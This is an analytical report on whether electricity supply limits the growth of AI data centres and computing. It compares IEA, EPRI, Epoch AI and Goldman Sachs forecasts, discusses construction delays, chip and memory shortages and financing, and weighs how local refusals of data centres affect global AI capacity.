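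OpenAI's Stargate programme has a similar gap between planned and operating capacity. Epoch AI expects it to exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026. In November, the first site, Abilene, reached nearly 1.1 GW including cooling, about an eighth of the expected 9 GW.

Some of the largest numbers in the debate count projects waiting for grid connections, but they do not show how much computing is waiting for power. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) cites 2,600 GW of projects in the United States, which are power plants and batteries, not data centres. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* gives more than 2,500 GW for the whole world, including large customers such as data centres. The American figure is higher than the world figure, so the two sources must count projects differently.

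### Comparing the forecasts

Some forecasters give the energy used in a year, in terawatt-hours (1 TWh is a million MWh), and others give capacity in gigawatts. Dividing annual energy by the 8,760 hours in a year gives average power, so 485 TWh a year is about 55 GW. Multiplying capacity by the share that data centres use on average also gives average power. The bank Goldman Sachs assumes that share is 70%.

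The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) projects that the world's data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The agency's later outlook, from November 2026, projects about 1,000 TWh. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, projects the capacity of AI data centres alone. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) and Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) cover the United States.

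| Forecast | Coverage | Start | End | Average power | Grid limits built in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2026 | All data centres, world | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950–1,000 TWh in 2030 | 55 GW, rising to 108–114 GW | Yes |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | AI only, world | 10 GW of capacity in 2025 | 120 GW of capacity in 2030 | 7 GW, rising to 84 GW | No |
| EPRI, 2026 | All data centres, US | 177–192 TWh in 2024 | 380–790 TWh in 2030 | 20–22 GW, rising to 43–90 GW | Partly |
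| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | All data centres, US | 31 GW of demand in 2025 | 66 GW in 2027 | 31 GW, rising to 66 GW | Partly |

The IEA would probably forecast higher demand if there were no supply limits. Investment and project plans have surged, but the agency has kept its central outlook close to its 2025 one. The slides *Key questions on energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) list the constraints as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory, and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. The agency thinks demand could exceed its outlook after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

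EPRI and Epoch AI based their forecast on chips instead. The computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, while energy efficiency was improving 1.4-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives power growth of about 1.64-fold a year, which would take 10 GW to roughly 120 GW in five years. Their other methods, which follow chip production or spending, give 60 to 140 GW. None of these methods starts from what grids can deliver, which their paper lists as a limitation in a companion forecast for single training runs.

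The two world forecasts differ most in their growth rates for AI. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year, after rising 50% in 2025. The EPRI and Epoch AI figure corresponds to growth of 64% a year.

Both American forecasts allow for some projects failing, whatever the reason. EPRI's range depends on how many planned projects companies build and how quickly they fill them. Its new scenarios are about 60% higher than those of 2024, mainly because announced projects and construction surged. Because the forecasts follow announcements so closely, a higher forecast adds little evidence that the announced sites will open.

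Goldman Sachs allows for expected delays in the construction schedule. If US data centres drew 66 GW all year, they would use about 578 TWh, close to the middle of EPRI's range for 2030. The bank therefore expects roughly the same demand three years earlier than EPRI does.

Longer-term forecasts are rising too. Latitude Media reports that BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US data centre capacity in 2035 by 83% in one revision, to 194 GW. One of the forecast's co-authors called the United States a really tough place to build data centres.

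### How earlier forecasts turned out

According to the IEA, data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with its projections, which included supply limits. This is a good result, but it covers only one year and the IEA assessed its own forecast.

The forecast without grid limits was too low. Growth of 64% from 10 GW in 2025 would have brought AI capacity to about 16 GW a year later. Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2025 was 30 GW, nearly twice as much. Part of the gap may come from the 10 GW starting point, which was a round figure drawn from several sources. Still, if power shortages had already held AI capacity well below its trend, a forecast that ignored them should have been too high.

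Epoch AI's estimates of total computing rely heavily on counting chips, so they may include chips that companies own but cannot yet switch on. But the IEA's satellite tracking of data centre sites also found rapid growth. The capacity of "AI factories", data centres designed for AI, more than tripled in 18 months, which means it at least doubled every year.

Goldman Sachs also seems to have been too cautious about 2026. In May it expected 13.6 GW of new US capacity that year, after allowing for delays. By late November its estimate was 18 GW, a third more, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍* (2026). But demand did not grow faster than expected. The May forecast implied that it would rise 32% in 2026, and 财联社's *抵制声浪愈演愈烈？* (2026) reports a rise of nearly 30%. Much of the extra capacity may therefore be in new buildings that are still filling up.

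### How much capacity arrives late

On 20 May 2026, Goldman Sachs forecast that about 60% of the data centre capacity scheduled for the following year would open on time, and about 50% of the capacity scheduled for the following two years. Historically the one-year figure was 72%, so the bank expected delays to get worse.

Much of the rest will open later, although press reports sometimes treat it as capacity that companies will never build. Suppose developers schedule 10 GW for one year, 20 GW for the next and 40 GW for the third, and 40% of each year's capacity opens a year late. They then complete 6 GW, 16 GW and 32 GW. From the second year on, the capacity they complete each year is 80% of what they scheduled, and it still doubles annually. Regular delays therefore lower the amount of computing at any date but do not slow its growth. Cancellations, or delays that get longer each year,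 reduce computing more.

According to Latitude Media, the research firm Sightline Climate found that 26% of 110 large data centres due in 2025 were late, and expected delays at 30–50% of those due in 2026. A quarter of the 2026 projects had not disclosed how they would get power.

The grid is only one cause of delay. Goldman Sachs names shortages of labour and equipment as the most common causes. According to Mills, by October 2026 Goldman Sachs had counted 86 projects that developers had cancelled or significantly delayed since January, and had linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. That leaves at most ten where the main cause was the grid, equipment or finance.

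This count probably understates the grid's effect. A developer who learns from the network company that power will take seven years may never announce the project, or may announce it with a later opening date, and neither would count as a delay. Local opposition and power supply problems can also overlap.

Future schedules are even less certain. Goldman Sachs expects US developers to add 52 GW in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). That is almost three times its estimate for 2026. But as of November 2026, developers had not begun work on about half of this capacity, and a typical data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has permits.

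### The case that power is the binding limit

Many AI company leaders say they cannot get enough electricity. Gillett cites Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who expects power to limit every future data centre. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would build larger training clusters if it had enough energy, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress that energy would limit the abundance of AI.

Gillett thinks the difficulty is connecting new data centres and power plants to the grid, not a lack of energy in the country. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* similarly argues that policy should focus on "speed-to-power", meaning how fast a site can get the electricity its chips need.

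Generation may run short too. Works in Progress, the magazine that published Gillett's essay, reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, expects to have too little power to meet demand in summer 2028. In 2025 PJM could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand.

Grid operators typically want at least 15% more generating capacity than peak demand. Samantha Dart of Goldman Sachs expects almost all US grids to lack critical spare capacity by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). Her colleague Jason Tofsky called power "probably the forever bottleneck".

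The statements by company leaders are weaker evidence than they appear, because an executive who says power is scarce may want faster permits or cheaper electricity, and a chip seller has reason to blame something other than chips. The 55-month wait applies to power plants. It matters to a data centre only if the centre needs a new plant, and it does not show how long the centre would wait for its own connection.

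### The case that developers can pay for faster power

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power shortages will add months to construction, not years. American electricity supply hardly grew for decades, but Epoch AI points out that demand was also flat. Real electricity prices stayed roughly steady, so companies had little reason to build more power plants. Epoch AI therefore rejects the common conclusion that the country has lost the ability to expand supply.

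The next step is an estimate of how much AI needs. Epoch AI takes a high case of 100 GW for US AI data centres in 2030, about 10% of the country's peak capacity. Meeting it would require total supply to grow by 2–3% a year, which last happened around the 1980s. Epoch AI then adds up possible sources:

| Source | Potential by 2030 (Epoch AI) | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines from two large manufacturers | More than 200 GW worldwide | Other countries and industries also want them |
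| New solar power | 200 GW, counted as 40 GW | Output stops at night, and some goes to other users |
| Data centres that cut demand at busy times | 76 GW if they give up 0.25% of their energy | Nobody has tried this at such a scale |

The most important argument is economic. In the largest data centres, chips cost about ten times as much as power. If the chips for a site cost US$100 million and its power US$10 million, tripling the power price would raise the total by 18%, from US$110 million to US$130 million. A company with a fixed budget could then buy about 15% less computing. At recent growth rates, AI computing grows by that much in less than two months.

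This makes expensive electricity a small obstacle, but a company cannot always get power sooner by paying more. It can outbid another customer for a turbine or choose a small, inefficient one that arrives quickly, but it can do much less to speed up a court case over a power line.

Epoch AI's estimates of potential supply are also larger than what AI companies could obtain. American sales brought in 20–40% of the turbine manufacturers' revenue. At that share, 200 GW of turbines would give the United States 40–80 GW. Planners count on about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak demand, which leaves 32–64 GW for all customers, including homes and factories. The 76 GW of flexible demand comes from the Duke study, which left out transmission limits.

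Forecasts of on-site power differ widely. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect more than 40 GW of it at American data centres by 2028. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas power worldwide by 2030. It calculates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30–70% more generating capacity than the site's demand. With turbines already scarce, the agency doubts that on-site plants will get data centres running sooner on a large scale.

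Both sides see grid connections as a bottleneck. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a later Epoch AI overview, Ostrovsky (2026) says this bottleneck has pushed companies towards on-site gas power. The two sides disagree about whether on-site plants, flexible demand and better locations can together replace enough of the missing connections.

The evidence up to the end of 2026 favours Epoch AI, because AI capacity grew faster than forecast even though connection queues were already long. The next two years will be a harder test, as Goldman Sachs expects 52 GW in 2028, up from 18 GW in 2026. A workaround that supplies 5 GW covers more than a quarter of the 2026 figure but less than a tenth of the 2028 figure.

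### Chips, memory, money and workers

A data centre needs power, chips, money and people to build it, and the scarcest of these limits how fast computing grows. If manufacturers can supply chips for 20 GW a year and developers have powered sites for 25 GW, more power adds no computing that year. Several shortages can still matter at once, since one company may have chips it can't power while another has a building but is waiting for chips.

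Ample power adds little AI computing without enough chips, as China's case shows. American export controls limit the country's access to the best chips. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare power capacity by 2030, three times what all the world's data centres will need, according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*. Yet China has about a quarter of global data centre capacity, compared with 44% for the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis.

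The IEA reports a global shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed, and expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. While the shortage continues, faster grid connections would add less computing than the queues suggest.

A lack of finance has not yet stopped the largest companies from expanding, but they are relying more on borrowing. According to Epoch AI, five American technology companies were on course to be spending more on investment than their operations brought in by the third quarter of 2026. Goldman Sachs expects the largest cloud companies to issue US$420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60% more than in 2026, and to pay for about 35% of their investment with debt. Epoch AI separately concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's expansion.

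Grid delays can limit funding, because a lender may refuse to finance a site with no date for electricity. A loss of confidence in AI profits would slow construction much more widely than a full substation would. Mills also notes that slower building could help by giving demand time to catch up with spending.

Worker shortages affect both data centres and the power supply. Fortune (2026) reports that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, sees the energy crisis as really a labour crisis. Martucci describes how a scarcity of skilled workers and equipment has led developers to turn to technologies they once thought too unwieldy. A developer who moves to a region with spare grid capacity may find too few electricians there.

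The IEA treats grids, turbines, memory and finance as limits that act together, which fits the evidence better than naming one permanent bottleneck. Power could still become the main limit if chip factories expand faster than grids, and grids would probably be slow to catch up.

### What slower power growth does to computing

The amount of computing depends on the power available and on how much computing each unit of power can do:

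growth in computing = growth in power × growth in efficiency

Suppose efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year. Over three years that is 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 2.74. If power doubles every year, it grows eightfold, and computing grows 8 × 2.74 = 22-fold. If power grows only 1.5-fold a year, computing grows about ninefold. The table is an illustration, not a forecast, and assumes that the rates stay constant:

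| Yearly growth in power | Power after three years | Computing after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × | 2.7 × |
| 1.25-fold (the IEA's average for AI-focused sites to 2030) | 2.0 × | 5.4 × |
| 1.5-fold | 3.4 × | 9 × |
| Twofold | 8 × | 22 × |
| 2.3-fold (the recent trend for the largest site) | 12 × | 33 × |

The top row is optimistic, because owners would have to replace all their old chips with the newest ones to achieve it. If power grew 1.5-fold a year, computing would still reach 22 times its starting level, but it would take about four years and two months instead of three.

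A single delay would set computing back without permanently slowing its growth. If power doubled every year but every project opened six months late, computing would grow 13-fold in three years instead of 22-fold. After that it would grow at the same yearly rate as without the delay, but stay six months behind. Epoch AI's claim that power adds months to construction is therefore consistent with a large shortfall at any given date, but not with a lasting fall in the growth rate.

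Recent measurements are mostly at the fast end of the table. The world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. With efficiency rising 1.4-fold a year, that implies power growth of about 2.3-fold. The record power for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record computing capacity every seven. Epoch AI puts the computing record at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025.

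The IEA reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, which matches the 1.5-fold row. Electricity use lags behind capacity because sites that open late in the year use little power that year, and new buildings take time to fill.

At these rates, AI capacity would grow from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to 240 GW at the end of 2028 if it doubled each year, or to about 101 GW if it grew 1.5-fold each year. If half of AI capacity is in the United States, as EPRI and Epoch AI assumed, the country would need to add 105 GW for AI in the faster case and 36 GW in the slower one.

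Goldman Sachs expects about 106 GW of new US data centre capacity over the same three years: 18 GW in 2026, 36 GW in 2027 (the May forecast) and 52 GW in 2028. For computing to keep doubling, AI would need nearly all of that capacity, and none of it could be cancelled. The slower case would need about a third. Growth between the two cases, which would mean nine to 22 times the computing, looks more likely than another three years of doubling.

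The amount of useful work AI can do with the same computing also changes. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, through better software as well as better chips. But companies keep introducing uses, such as video generation and AI agents, that need far more energy than a short written answer.

### When a city's refusal reduces the world total

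When a city refuses a data centre, companies usually install the chips elsewhere. Suppose the chips available in a year need 20 GW, and developers have sites with 25 GW of power. If a city rejects a 1 GW site, the remaining sites have 24 GW, and companies can still install every chip. If the sites had only 18 GW, the same refusal would cut that year's new computing from 18 GW to 17 GW until someone found or built a replacement site.

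Even then, one city has little effect on global AI capacity. If a refused 100 MW project opens elsewhere a year later, the world has 100 MW less for that year, about 0.3% of AI capacity at the end of 2025. Ireland's 2,000 MW of applications in 2021 would be about 7% if they had all been for AI, but most data centres around Dublin serve ordinary cloud customers.

In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin similarly attributes the shortage less to a global lack of electricity than to local bottlenecks where large data centres appear quickly.

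A limit on the size of one site need not limit total AI computing, because companies can divide a training run among several sites. EPRI and Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs could need 4 to 16 GW each by 2030, while the largest American power plant can produce about 7 GW. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centres in different metropolitan areas, and has reportedly built linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. Sites that close may still depend on the same congested transmission lines, so avoiding a regional shortage requires sites farther apart and more fibre to connect them. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

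Refusing data centres in one region reduces total AI computing when other regions run out of spare capacity too. Goldman Sachs expects power to become less reliable in the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest markets, and thinks they may have to turn some data centres away. Tennessee, New England and Florida already have very little spare capacity. Texas and Georgia are in a better position because they plan many new power plants, so developers refused elsewhere are likely to go there.

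Displaced projects can also delay other projects. A developer who loses a grid connection and buys gas turbines instead may take them from another data centre. That data centre then has to wait, and the world's total computing capacity falls by about as much as if the first project had never been built.

Politics could rule out some of the places where developers can still build. 财联社 reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants to pause permits for new data centres until the state has laws to protect residents. Texas and Virginia account for 36% of the US capacity that Goldman Sachs expects in 2028, or about 19 GW. Developers could not easily move that much capacity to other states in two years. Moving abroad may also become harder, since President Trump has threatened very large taxes on American companies that build data centres in other countries.
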